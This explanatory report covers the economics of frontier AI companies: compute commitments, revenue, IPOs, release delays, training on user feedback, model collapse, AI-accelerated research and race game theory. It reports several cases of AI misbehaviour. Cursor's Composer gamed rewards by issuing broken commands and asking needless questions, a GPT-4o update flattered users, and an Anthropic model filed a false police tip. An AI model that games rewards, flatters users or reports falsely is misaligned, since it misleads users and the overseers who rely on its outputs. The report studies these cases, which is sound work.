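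Suppose, for illustration, that a personal agent uses $1 of computing a day. Each subscriber on a $20 monthly plan would then cost $30 a month to serve, so the company would lose money. OpenAI at first limited Dots, which one of its managers had called "compute-heavy", to its $100 plan. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) reports that by December OpenAI had a model, GPT-6.2 Sol, that it said did the harder everyday tasks at about one-seventh of the earlier cost. At that rate, serving the subscriber in this example would cost a little over $4 a month. OpenAI opened Dots to its $20 plan that week.

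Advertising brings in some money from people who don't subscribe. Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, said that ChatGPT's advertising was bringing in money at a rate of $2 billion a year before the holidays, and that the rate reached $3 billion after Cyber Monday, the online sales day on 30 November. EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) questions whether a rate measured during a shopping rush will last. The higher figure is only about 6% of OpenAI's income.

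Commissions on purchases are even less proven. When OpenAI first let people buy things inside ChatGPT, in September 2025, it said shops would pay a small fee on each completed sale. If an agent books a $900 trip and the company that runs it keeps 2%, the company earns $18, nearly as much as a month's subscription. Commissions also give the company a reason to favour shops that pay them, which could make the agent's recommendations worse.

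Google is in a different position because its search advertising already pays for nearly everything else. Alphabet's revenue for 2025 was over $400 billion, and in February 2026 the company reported more than 750 million monthly users of its Gemini app. Google can afford to run a chatbot at a loss for years, but it can't easily afford to lose people's questions, and the advertising that goes with them, to another company's chatbot. Google also profits from its rival Anthropic. It supplies Anthropic with computing and holds a stake in the company worth more than $100 billion, according to Milwaukee Sun's *Anthropic prices IPO at USD 83 per share*.

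### What the income has to cover

By late October 2026, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had committed more than $3 trillion to future spending, according to a Bloomberg count reported in The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out*. The total covers data centres, equipment, energy and leases of up to 30 years, so the spending is spread over a long time. It also includes some items unrelated to AI, and therefore overstates AI spending. Goldman Sachs estimates AI capital spending at about $7.6 trillion between 2026 and 2031, as cited by R&D World.

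These five companies own or lease much of the equipment, and AI developers rent it from them. Anthropic has committed to paying at least $475 billion for cloud computing, and as much as $750 billion including chip leases. According to Kahn, Anthropic must pay much of this even if its customers barely use its models. Many of those customers can cut their use or leave with little or no notice. In June, Anthropic had about $10.8 billion of contracted sales still to deliver, roughly 2% of the $475 billion.

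Anthropic's prospectus says the company must grow its customer base and "expand revenue rapidly" to generate the cash for these commitments. It also says the company expects growth to slow. A prospectus is a legal document in which companies list what could go wrong, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the managers may be less gloomy than its tone suggests, but the contracts it describes are real.

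In the first half of 2026 Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on computing to serve its customers and $9.7 billion, about four-fifths of the combined amount, on computing and infrastructure to develop future models. If revenue fell, Anthropic could in principle cut research and keep its current models running at a profit, but few investors would then value it as highly, because they have paid for growth.

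OpenAI depends even more on outside money. It expects to spend $45 billion more than it takes in this year, according to a report in *The Information* that Forlini cites. It has also had trouble raising $20 billion from investors after lowering both the amount and the valuation it wanted. In *OpenAI Trails Its Own Q4 Revenue Target by 20% as GPT-6.2 Stumbles*, Faisal (2026) writes that people familiar with the company blamed stalled sales mainly on the weak debut of its newest model. Consumers and businesses both spent less in October and November than OpenAI had expected. The disappointing model thus hurt revenue within weeks, while the company was trying to raise money.

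### A three-month delay, worked through

An invented example shows why fixed costs matter. A company takes in $12 billion a quarter from its current model. It owes $8 billion a quarter for data centres, whatever happens, and has $2 billion of other costs. It expects a new model to raise sales to $15 billion in the quarter after release.

Shortly before the release, the model does badly on a safety test, and the company postpones it by three months. In the meantime, a rival releases a better model, and customers move a tenth of their spending to it. The last column is calculated as if the data-centre bill shrank in line with sales, as it would if the company paid only for what it used.

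| Billions of dollars in the quarter | Released on time | Late, fixed bill | Late, flexible bill |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sales | 15.0 | 10.8 | 10.8 |
| Data centres | 8.0 | 8.0 | 5.8 |
| Other costs | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Left over | 5.0 | 0.8 | 3.0 |

Sales are 28% lower than planned, but the company loses 84% of the money it expected to have left if its bill is fixed, and about 40% if the bill is flexible. Without a rival's release, sales would have stayed at $12 billion and the company would have kept $2 billion, so more than a quarter of the damage comes from the competitor.

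The example leaves out some things that reduce the harm from a delay. Customers may return once the new model appears. The company can launch other products on its old model, as OpenAI did with Dots. It can also use the spare computers for research, so the delay may even make the following model arrive sooner. The computers would sit idle only if training were delayed and there were no other work for them.

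A rich company can survive a quarter like this, but it is under pressure because it has to explain the quarter to lenders and investors and doesn't know whether the next test will go better.

### Why Anthropic listed its shares and OpenAI waited

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. Anthropic (2026) reports that the offering raised about $93.5 billion at $83 a share. The company received $91.6 billion of this, and existing shareholders received the rest. The previous record was $85.7 billion, which SpaceX raised in June.

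Seven technology companies bought another $26.0 billion of shares in a private sale. They included Google, Microsoft and the chip makers Nvidia and AMD, all of which supply computing equipment or services that Anthropic uses. Anthropic will use some of the money they invested to pay them for these supplies. These suppliers gain when Anthropic grows and buys more, and would lose as both suppliers and shareholders if it slowed down.

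The offering also made it easier for Anthropic to be patient. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) calculates that the company already had $131 billion and that its operations brought in more cash than they used in the first half of the year. The new money would have raised its total to nearly $250 billion, before fees and later spending. That is enough to absorb several bad quarters, but it covers only about half of the smaller figure for its computing commitments.

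Ordinary shareholders cannot easily force Anthropic to release a model. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes it as a public benefit corporation, which must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and a stated public purpose. A trust whose members have no financial stake chooses most of the board, and a company that the founders control has 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. Shareholders can still sell their shares, and a falling share price makes it harder to raise money and to keep employees whose pay includes shares. The legal structure allows managers to put safety before profit but does not require them to.

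Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in September that the company would not go public in 2026, calling it an "ill-advised moment" to do so. *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year* (Ma, 2026) quotes him as saying that the company had a lot to do on safety and on working with governments. This is a sensible reason to wait, since a newly listed company has to answer for its sales every three months, though it is also the most flattering one available. OpenAI's revenue stalled after the interview, so the stall can't explain the decision, but the company's heavy spending was already known and could have been a factor.

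Although OpenAI has waited to list its shares, it still needs investors to cover this year's losses, and they know it may list in 2027. A slow winter would lower the price it could ask for its shares.

### Costs that favour caution

Some costs of these products rise when a company is careless. In October 2026 eight US state attorneys general sued OpenAI, after Florida filed a similar suit in June. The eight allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, particularly for children, when it was not, and that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and assisted or failed to discourage suicide. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, a Tech Policy Press article on the cases, also counts more than a dozen private suits. OpenAI says it has industry-leading protections for young users.

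No court has yet decided how much companies owe for such harm, and even a large settlement might be small compared with $50 billion a year in sales. Insurance is a more serious problem. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that the whole insurance industry may be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident (Nolan, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, 2026). A company that can't insure itself against a disaster has a financial reason to prevent one if it expects to survive long enough to pay for the damage.

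Companies may have to answer for more when they offer agents. Police officials in Philadelphia said that an Anthropic model submitted a false tip in a murder investigation in July 2026, according to ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026). A chatbot that couldn't contact anyone could have made up the same story, but only its user would have read it.

Lawsuits mostly punish companies for harm to people who use their products or come into contact with them. They encourage companies to add safeguards, limit what agents can do or delay a release. They give companies little reason to slow the research behind the next model, and a company might even decide that a more capable model would make fewer of the mistakes that lead to lawsuits.

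Anthropic's success is some evidence that safety attracts customers. It has talked about the dangers of AI more than most of its competitors, and its revenue has grown faster than OpenAI's. Businesses that let a model handle their accounts or customers' data have good reason to choose one that behaves predictably. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) attributes Anthropic's lead largely to its early focus on such businesses.

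But businesses may have chosen Anthropic for other reasons. Milwaukee Sun attributes the growth in 2026 largely to Claude Code, a programming tool that people buy because it writes good software. Mowshowitz connects slower growth in the third quarter to customers who disliked several of Anthropic's models and were impressed by OpenAI's Astra. If buyers were paying mainly for caution, a rival's stronger model should not have mattered so much.

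Anthropic has also lost business by restricting how its models are used. After it refused to let the US government use them for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using them. The Pentagon then designated the company a security risk. According to Nolan, Anthropic warns that the dispute may lead other customers to delay or forgo purchases, or to demand more protection in their contracts.

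Customers probably pay for the kinds of safety they can notice, such as an agent that doesn't delete their files or leak their data. They have much less reason to pay for precautions against a disaster that would mostly hurt other people. If a company spends three months checking whether its next model can escape from a test environment, its customers see no immediate benefit, and a competitor's customers get the same protection for free.

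Longer contracts could ease the pressure somewhat. Anthropic now offers businesses lower prices if they commit to a minimum spend over several years, with no right to cancel. It wants the steady income to match its computing bills, but the contracts would also help if a model arrived three months late, because customers who had already committed the next year's spending couldn't take it to a rival.

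## How do users, the web and AI itself help improve the next model?

A popular chatbot earns its company income and also provides conversations and ratings that the company can use to train its next model. The company can also collect new writing from the web, including text that earlier models wrote, and its researchers can give some of their work to its existing models. A company could use its models for research even if it had no customers, though people sometimes describe all of these methods as AI "improving itself".

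### How conversations become training data

Talking to a chatbot does not immediately change it. The company stores the conversation and may later select it for a training run, after trying to remove personal details.

OpenAI trains on conversations from ordinary ChatGPT accounts unless the user turns this off. Anthropic generally did not train on consumers' chats until 2025, when it asked users whether to allow it, with the switch set to yes by default. It keeps chats for up to five years if the user agrees, and for about 30 days otherwise. Google also uses chats from its Gemini app by default, and human reviewers read some of them.

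All three companies exclude business customers' data from training unless the customer agrees. This matters most for Anthropic, which earns most of its revenue from businesses and so, by default, can't train on much of its most valuable traffic.

Companies can learn from the conversations they collect. A thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. If a user asks for an email and then pastes in a corrected version, that version can serve as an example of a better answer. An agent's records may show whether a booking went through, which is a better measure of the agent's work than the user's opinion.

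Programming is especially good for this, because a programmer's next action often shows whether a suggestion was useful. Cursor's code editor has a feature called Tab that suggests the next edit. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, describes how the company uses accepted and rejected suggestions to train Tab's model, which handles more than 400 million requests a day.

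Cursor applies a similar method to Composer, its programming agent. In each cycle, Cursor collects billions of tokens from live use, converts users' reactions into rewards and adjusts the model's weights. It then runs tests to check that the new version isn't worse, and releases it. The cycle takes about five hours, so Cursor can release several versions a day.

Cursor measured the benefit by giving different versions of Composer 1.5 to different users. With the live training, the agent's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and delays fell by 10.3%. Daily Dose of Data Science, a teaching site, argues that such gains compound as new versions come out every few hours. They may, but the easiest improvements usually come first, and a single comparison can't show how long the gains continue.

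Composer also found ways to get better scores without doing better work. According to a summary on daily.dev, it learned to issue broken commands to avoid negative rewards, and to put off edits, which users might reject, by asking unnecessary questions.

### The flattering ChatGPT update

OpenAI had a more public failure of this kind when it released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

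OpenAI gave a fuller explanation in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). It had combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

An invented example shows how this can happen. A user asks for an opinion on a bad business plan. A frank answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.4 on predicted thumbs-ups, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If thumbs-ups count for 10% of the total, the frank answer scores higher overall, 0.76 to 0.63. If they count for 40%, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.72 to 0.64, so training makes flattery more likely.

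OpenAI had tested the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it, though some of its expert testers thought the model felt slightly off. The company had no specific test for flattery and released the update because of the good results with users. Those results relied partly on the same thumbs-up ratings used in training, so they were poorly suited to exposing the problem.

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. In its first explanation, which Willison (2025) quotes, the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". It has since added tests for flattery and decided that problems with a model's behaviour can block a release.

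The episode partly supports Jacob Hilton's argument, from the dispute over WebGPT, that releasing models reveals problems. Two days of public use showed what weeks of testing had missed. OpenAI also realised how many people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, but those people received the bad advice before the company found the problem.

### Do more users give a company a lasting lead?

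In theory, the user-data loop could protect whichever company gets ahead. More users provide more data, the data improve the product, and the better product attracts more users. In *When Data Creates Competitive Advantage* (2020), the economists Andrei Hagiu and Julian Wright argue that a lead lasts only if customer data add a lot to the product's value, keep adding to it as the company collects more, and stay relevant, and if competitors cannot easily copy the improvements.

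Each extra rating is probably less useful as a company collects more of them. Suppose a company wants to know what share of users prefer a shorter style of answer. The typical error is about half a percentage point with 10,000 ratings and about a twentieth of a point with a million. A rival with only 10,000 ratings can tell which style most people prefer, unless opinion is almost evenly divided.

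Search engines have learned from users' clicks for decades, so they offer evidence of how much user data helps. In *Search Engines and Data Retention* (2017), Lesley Chiou and Catherine Tucker found little evidence that results became less accurate when search companies kept records for a shorter time. But in *How Important Are User-Generated Data for Search Result Quality?*, Tobias Klein and colleagues found that a small search engine could match Google on popular searches but did worse on rare ones, where it had few past searches to learn from.

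Chatbots also receive many unusual requests, and a large company may have an advantage in handling them. However, a language model has already learned about many rare subjects in pre-training, while a search engine that relies on clicks has little data on rare queries. The search studies therefore probably overstate how much a chatbot company needs its own users' data.

Some rivals have caught up without a large number of users. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek, which had far fewer users than OpenAI, released R1, a model that roughly matched OpenAI's o1 in mathematics and programming. DeepSeek trained R1 largely on problems whose answers a computer could check. OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had also trained on answers from OpenAI's models. If so, feedback from ChatGPT's users may have helped DeepSeek too, because that feedback had shaped those answers.

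Cursor is a less clear-cut case. According to Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, the company started from an open-source model and specialised it using real customer activity. DeepLearning.AI's *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Composer 2.5 beat the lower reasoning settings of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on a set of programming tests. It cost $0.44 per task, against $4.14 for Claude Opus 4.7 at its highest setting. Cursor has a much smaller audience than ChatGPT, but its users spend their time on exactly the work Composer is meant to do. That, together with a good model released by somebody else to start from, can apparently make up for a company's small audience.

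People may also stay with an assistant because it has information about their habits, but that information does not make the company's next model more capable.

### What a model learns from the web

When a chatbot opens a web page, the text becomes part of its input, but its weights stay the same. Suppose a museum in Lisbon changes its closing day from Monday to Tuesday. A chatbot that opens the museum's site can give the new day. If the user then starts a new chat with search turned off, the chatbot will probably still say Monday. Some products have a memory feature that saves notes and adds them to later conversations, but this also changes the input, not the weights.

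Only a later training run can add the new closing day to the model's weights. Companies collect text for training with crawlers, programs that automatically visit and copy web pages. OpenAI has one crawler for training data and another for its search service, so a publisher can ask OpenAI to leave a site out of training but still include it in search results. The request is a line in a public file on the site, and it works only if the crawler's owner chooses to respect it.

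Companies also pay for text. In 2024 OpenAI signed agreements with News Corp, the *Financial Times* and Reddit, among others. Getting text without permission can be expensive. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries.

Browsing can still contribute to training indirectly. A stored conversation may include the searches the model tried, the pages it opened and the user's reaction. Developers also have models practise browsing during training and reward good results, as OpenAI did in some of its WebGPT experiments. These rewards change the model's weights, and the model mainly learns how to search.

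### What happens when models learn from text by other models

Language models write a growing share of the web, and some of that text ends up in the training data of later models. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues tested an extreme version of this in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024). They trained a small language model on text from Wikipedia, trained the next model on its output, and repeated the process. The text got worse with each generation and eventually turned into nonsense. Keeping a tenth of the original data in each round made the decline much milder.

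When models train on pages written by earlier models, rare things tend to disappear first. Suppose one page in a thousand mentions a certain village festival, and a model that has learned this exact rate writes a thousand new pages. There is a 37% chance that none of them mentions the festival. If none does, and the next model trains only on those pages, it can't learn that the festival exists, and neither can later models trained the same way.

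On the real web, new text joins the old text instead of replacing it. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues used a simple mathematical model to show why this matters. If each generation's data replace the last, the error grows in proportion to the number of generations, so after ten generations it is ten times as large. If the data accumulate, the error never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, times its original size. Accumulating data also prevented collapse in their experiments with language models.

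The web is therefore unlikely to ruin future models as Shumailov's experiment might suggest, especially since companies filter what they collect. Smaller damage is more plausible. For example, a chatbot may invent a fact, someone may post it, and the next model may learn it from several sites that copied the post.

Companies also produce model-written data on purpose. A model can attempt a mathematics problem 64 times, and a program can keep only the attempts that reach the right answer. Training on those attempts can make the next model better than the one that wrote them, because the checking adds information about which answers are right. This works less well where a program can't check the answer. For example, a company that keeps the essays users like best may run into the same problem as OpenAI's flattering update.

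### AI that does AI research

Recursive self-improvement means that AI systems do a growing share of the work of building more capable AI systems. Some people use the term only for the end point, where a system designs and develops its successor entirely on its own. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* uses this narrower meaning and says that this hasn't happened yet.

Improving a model involves choosing an idea, writing code to test it, running experiments, finding out why they fail and deciding which results to use. On 18 November 2026, OpenAI published new estimates of how well its agents handle such work, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports the main figures. In October, agents working without human help completed an estimated 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four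 to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%.

The results varied widely by type of work. Between 1 August and 18 October, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of tasks that involved writing code to run finished models and serve them to users.

#### What OpenAI's figures leave out

The 46% is the success rate on tasks that researchers chose to give to agents, not the share of OpenAI's research that agents do. OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed what they delegate. For example, if agents succeed at 60% of routine tasks and 20% of unusual ones, increasing the routine share of tasks from 10% to 65% would raise the overall success rate from 24% to 46%, even if the agents were no better than before.

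The agents may also have looked worse because researchers changed what they delegated to them. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) described researchers handing over longer and higher-level tasks as the year went on. If this continued, the agents improved by more than the new figures suggest. The September analysis also used an AI program to judge whether tasks had succeeded, and it left out those with uncertain outcomes.

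Even an accurate success rate would not show how much faster research is going. Suppose a project needs 20 hours of coding and 20 hours of choosing ideas, waiting for experiments and judging results. If agents cut the coding to four hours, the project takes 24 hours instead of 40, which is about 1.7 times as fast. If they cut the coding to nothing, the project is only twice as fast. OpenAI makes a similar point about its own work, and expects computing power to become a more important limit as other obstacles disappear.

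Choosing ideas is still mostly a job for people. High-level planning made up a tiny part of what OpenAI's agents wrote. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), researchers whom OpenAI interviewed criticised the agents' research judgement. They credited humans with the GPT-6 Astra ideas they discussed, but said Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, had helped produce key insights for GPT-6.2 Astra. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent would have given up 40% of their team's staff to keep access to the best agents for three months.

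#### Evidence from Anthropic

Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's systems as of May 2026. The typical Anthropic engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though the company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

Tests with a fixed goal give a clearer picture. Anthropic regularly asks its models to speed up a program that trains a small AI model. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make the program four times as fast. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast on average. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast.

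Anthropic has also looked at judgement, where people still have the advantage. It collected 129 moments when a researcher had made a poor choice, and asked its models what to do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the work had turned out, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64% of the time. For Anthropic's best model from five months earlier, the figure was 51%. The increase is better evidence that the models are improving. It does not show that Claude has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers, because Anthropic picked moments when the researcher had chosen badly.

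METR, the evaluation group that investigated the Hugging Face break-in, spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and compared how quickly the company's models were improving with their earlier pace. It estimated that they were improving 1.9 times as fast on clearly defined tasks, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the tests are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI, and is confident that faster growth in computing power does not explain it.

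Outsiders can't fully check this conclusion. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. The study also had no comparison group of researchers working without AI. However, Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) notes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, which makes it less likely that their expectations biased the finding.

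#### A sceptic's reading

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) argues that popular forecasts rely too much on tidy tests. He takes the trends in test results, which predict how long a task AI can complete 80% of the time, and compares them with data from real work at OpenAI and Google. For 1 September, the trend gives 26.7 hours, which is 133 times his central estimate of about 12 minutes for real work at OpenAI.

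This is compatible with OpenAI's 46%, since an agent can complete nearly half of three-hour tasks without being able to complete four-fifths of them. Real tasks may also be vague or impossible, which lowers the success rate for people too. Naam's comparison is a good reason to distrust forecasts that AI will soon do months of research alone. It is a weaker reason to doubt METR's estimate, because an agent that often fails can still save a researcher time if its failures waste little time and are easy to spot.

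Gains from AI research can also build on each other. If a new model takes six months to develop and each one after it takes 20% less time than the last, five models take about 20 months instead of 30. Whether this continues depends on the parts of research that are hardest to speed up. METR saw no obvious obstacle to further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic removed the analysis of possible obstacles from the public version.

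### What would continue if companies could not release models

If a government banned companies from offering new models to the public but let them continue their research, their user data would come only from employees, paid testers and stored conversations. Companies could learn from these for a while, but they would no longer see how millions of people react to a new model, and would probably find problems such as flattery later.

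Companies could still collect and license text from the web, and their internal models could still browse it. A ban might even reduce the amount of model-written text that gets into future training data, although people would keep using open-weight models they had already downloaded.

A ban on sales would affect AI research by AI the least, because a company can use a model for this without releasing it. Mowshowitz points out that the acceleration at Anthropic is much clearer when unreleased models are included. A restriction on internal use, such as a waiting period before a company may use a new model to help build its successor, would affect this work more directly than a ban on sales.

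Even when a company restricts internal work on one model, research can continue on others. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI found early signs that its Astra model might have critical hacking abilities, and it moved work on the model to more secure systems. Over the next week, the computing power used for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59%. Researchers moved most of the freed computing power to other models, offsetting about 85% of the drop.

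A ban on releases would also free the computers that now serve customers. Serving customers took about a fifth of Anthropic's computing spending in the first half of 2026, so moving that share to research would have increased the research budget by about a quarter. But the company would then have had no new products to sell, and would have had to fund everything with revenue from its existing ones.

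## Why is it costly for one company to slow down alone?

A company that slows its research alone loses sales to its rivals and removes only part of the danger, because the rivals continue their research. Economists and philosophers have used game theory, the mathematical study of choices that affect one another, to work out when a company would slow down anyway. Their answers depend mostly on how much the company expects to lose in a catastrophe and how quickly it can see what its rivals are doing.

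### A game with two companies

Suppose two companies must each choose whether to race or to pace. A company earns a commercial value *v* if there is no catastrophe and loses *D* if there is one. If the chance of a catastrophe is *p*, the company's expected payoff is (1 − *p*)*v* − *pD*.

The numbers in this example are invented. If both companies make the same choice, they split the market evenly and each gets a commercial value of 5. If only one races, it gets 9 and its rival gets 1. The chance of a catastrophe is 5% if both pace, 20% if one races and 25% if both race. A lone racer that would lose 10 in a catastrophe can therefore expect 80% of 9 minus 20% of 10, which is 5.2. The table gives the company's payoff in every situation, for a small loss and a large one.

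| Choices | Commercial value | Chance of catastrophe | Payoff if *D* = 10 | Payoff if *D* = 30 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both pace | 5 | 5% | 4.25 | 3.25 |
| Company races, rival paces | 9 | 20% | 5.20 | 1.20 |
| Company paces, rival races | 1 | 20% | −1.20 | −5.20 |
| Both race | 5 | 25% | 1.25 | −3.75 |

If a catastrophe lowers the company's payoff by 10, racing gives it a higher payoff than pacing whatever the rival does. If the rival paces, the company gets 5.20 by racing and 4.25 by pacing. If the rival races, the company gets 1.25 by racing and loses 1.20 by pacing. Both companies therefore race and get 1.25 each, although they would have gotten 4.25 each if both had paced. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, after a story about two suspects who both confess though both would do better by staying silent.

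If the loss from a catastrophe is 30, a company's best choice depends on what its rival does. When the rival paces, the company gains 3.25 by pacing and 1.20 by racing, so it should pace. When the rival races, the company loses 5.20 by pacing and 3.75 by racing, so it should race too. This is a stag hunt, in which two hunters can catch a stag only together, but each may go after a hare instead if he doubts that the other will stay at his post.

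Trust makes a difference only in the stag hunt. There, a company that trusts its rival to pace already wants to pace too, and it races only because it fears that the rival will race. In the prisoner's dilemma, a company gains 0.95 by racing even when it is certain its rival will pace, so a reliable promise from the rival doesn't change its choice. The payoffs have to change, and a fine of 1 for racing would be just enough to make pacing the better reply to a rival that paces.

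With these numbers, the prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt once the loss *D* exceeds about 16, and above 59, pacing is best even if the other company races. But *D* is only what the company itself would lose. The public could lose far more in a catastrophe than the company is worth, and a company that cares only about profit would ignore the difference. The two companies may also disagree about *D*. If one expects to lose 30 and the other 10, the second will race whatever the first does, so the first will race too.

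*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a race that continues no matter how large the shared catastrophe would be. This can happen in the two-company game if we change it so that a single racer creates the full 25% risk. A company whose rival is racing then can't change the risk, so *D* doesn't affect its decision, and racing always leaves it 3 better off than pacing. But if both companies were already pacing and each stood to lose more than 10, neither would want to start racing.

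Public debate mostly treats the problem as a prisoner's dilemma. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) used the term after employees of AI companies cited "intense competitive pressure" in a petition for pacing AI development. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay by a philosophy teacher, rejects it. Whether the label is right affects what a government or an industry should do, because a prisoner's dilemma calls for penalties, while in a stag hunt good information about rivals may be enough.

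### Cutting corners to finish first

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between *n* teams to be the first to build a very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, *μ*. It chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

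A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the level of enmity between teams. At *e* = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a tiny amount, *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning instead of a rival is worth *se*, so the team gains *εse*/*μ* on average. But the team wins one time in *n*, and its win is then more likely by *ε* to end in disaster, so it also loses *ε*/*n* on average. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the loss, at *s* = *μ*/(*en*). If that figure is above 1, they choose complete safety. Either result is a Nash equilibrium, meaning no team can do better by changing only its own choice.

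The paper also has formulas for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. The table applies all three formulas to a race with maximum enmity, where differences in capability can be up to twice the benefit of dropping all precautions (*μ* = 2).

| What each team knows | Risk of disaster, two teams | Risk of disaster, five teams |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
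| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

More teams usually mean more danger, because a team in a crowded race is less likely to win and so has less reason to worry about what happens if it does. The exception is when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a great deal. In that case, only weak teams take big risks, and a weak team is unlikely to beat many others. Reducing enmity between teams always lowers the danger. In the race with five uninformed teams, halving enmity cuts the risk of disaster from 60% to 20%.

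Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that, in their model, the race is safest when no team knows how any team is doing, including itself. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble, and a leader that knows a rival is close behind has a reason to drop its precautions.

That is a poor argument for secrecy among today's AI companies. Each team in the model chooses its level of safety once and cannot respond to the others. The information in the model is only about who is ahead, while companies that want to slow down together also need to know whether their rivals are keeping to an agreement.

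### What makes cooperation easier

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, looked for ways out of such races. They defined cooperation as companies maintaining an acceptable level of investment in safety, security and social benefit while still competing on everything else.

"The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development" identifies five factors that make a company more willing to cooperate. It helps if the company trusts the others, if everyone gains a lot from cooperating, and if everyone loses a lot when nobody cooperates. It also helps if a company loses little by cooperating alone and gains little by taking advantage of a cautious rival.

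Their formula shows how much trust the stag hunt requires. If a company thinks its rival will pace with probability *q*, pacing is worth 3.25*q* − 5.20(1 − *q*) and racing is worth 1.20*q* − 3.75(1 − *q*). Pacing is better once *q* exceeds about 41%, so it can be the better choice even if the company thinks its rival will probably race.

The other factors can lower that figure. If long customer contracts let a company that paces alone keep a commercial value of 2 instead of 1, a 24% chance that the rival will pace is enough. If a lone racer could gain only 7 instead of 9, the figure would be 28%.

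Askell and colleagues thought that simple games like this one make cooperation look harder than it is. Real companies deal with each other repeatedly, so they can reward restraint and retaliate against cheating. Trust can grow when each company sees the other cooperate, though it can also collapse when one sees the other cheat. In the games, a company either cooperates or doesn't, but real companies may disagree in good faith about whether one of them has broken an agreement.

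How much a company loses by slowing down also depends on how valuable it is to be first, which Askell and colleagues considered uncertain. A company that follows can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes, which makes being first less valuable. DeepSeek's success in catching up with OpenAI in 2025 fits this view. OpenAI's sales stalled after a weak model launch in late 2026, which fits it less well because it suggests that being behind can be expensive even if nobody leads for long.

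Drug companies also want to be first, but they don't usually skip safety tests to get there. Askell and colleagues think this is because regulators, courts and customers hold them responsible for more of the harm they cause. An industry can also partly regulate itself. American nuclear operators have an institute that inspects their plants and shares good practice. It has a better reputation than a similar programme in the chemical industry, possibly because it works with a government regulator that can impose penalties.

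### When the threat of a race keeps companies at a safe pace

Even in a prisoner's dilemma, both companies can have a reason to slow down if the game is repeated. Suppose they play the game with *D* = 10 every quarter, and each will race forever if the other ever races. Leaving aside the chance that a catastrophe ends the game, a company that cheats gains 0.95 in the first quarter and loses 3.00 in every later quarter, so one quarter of retaliation is enough to wipe out the gain.

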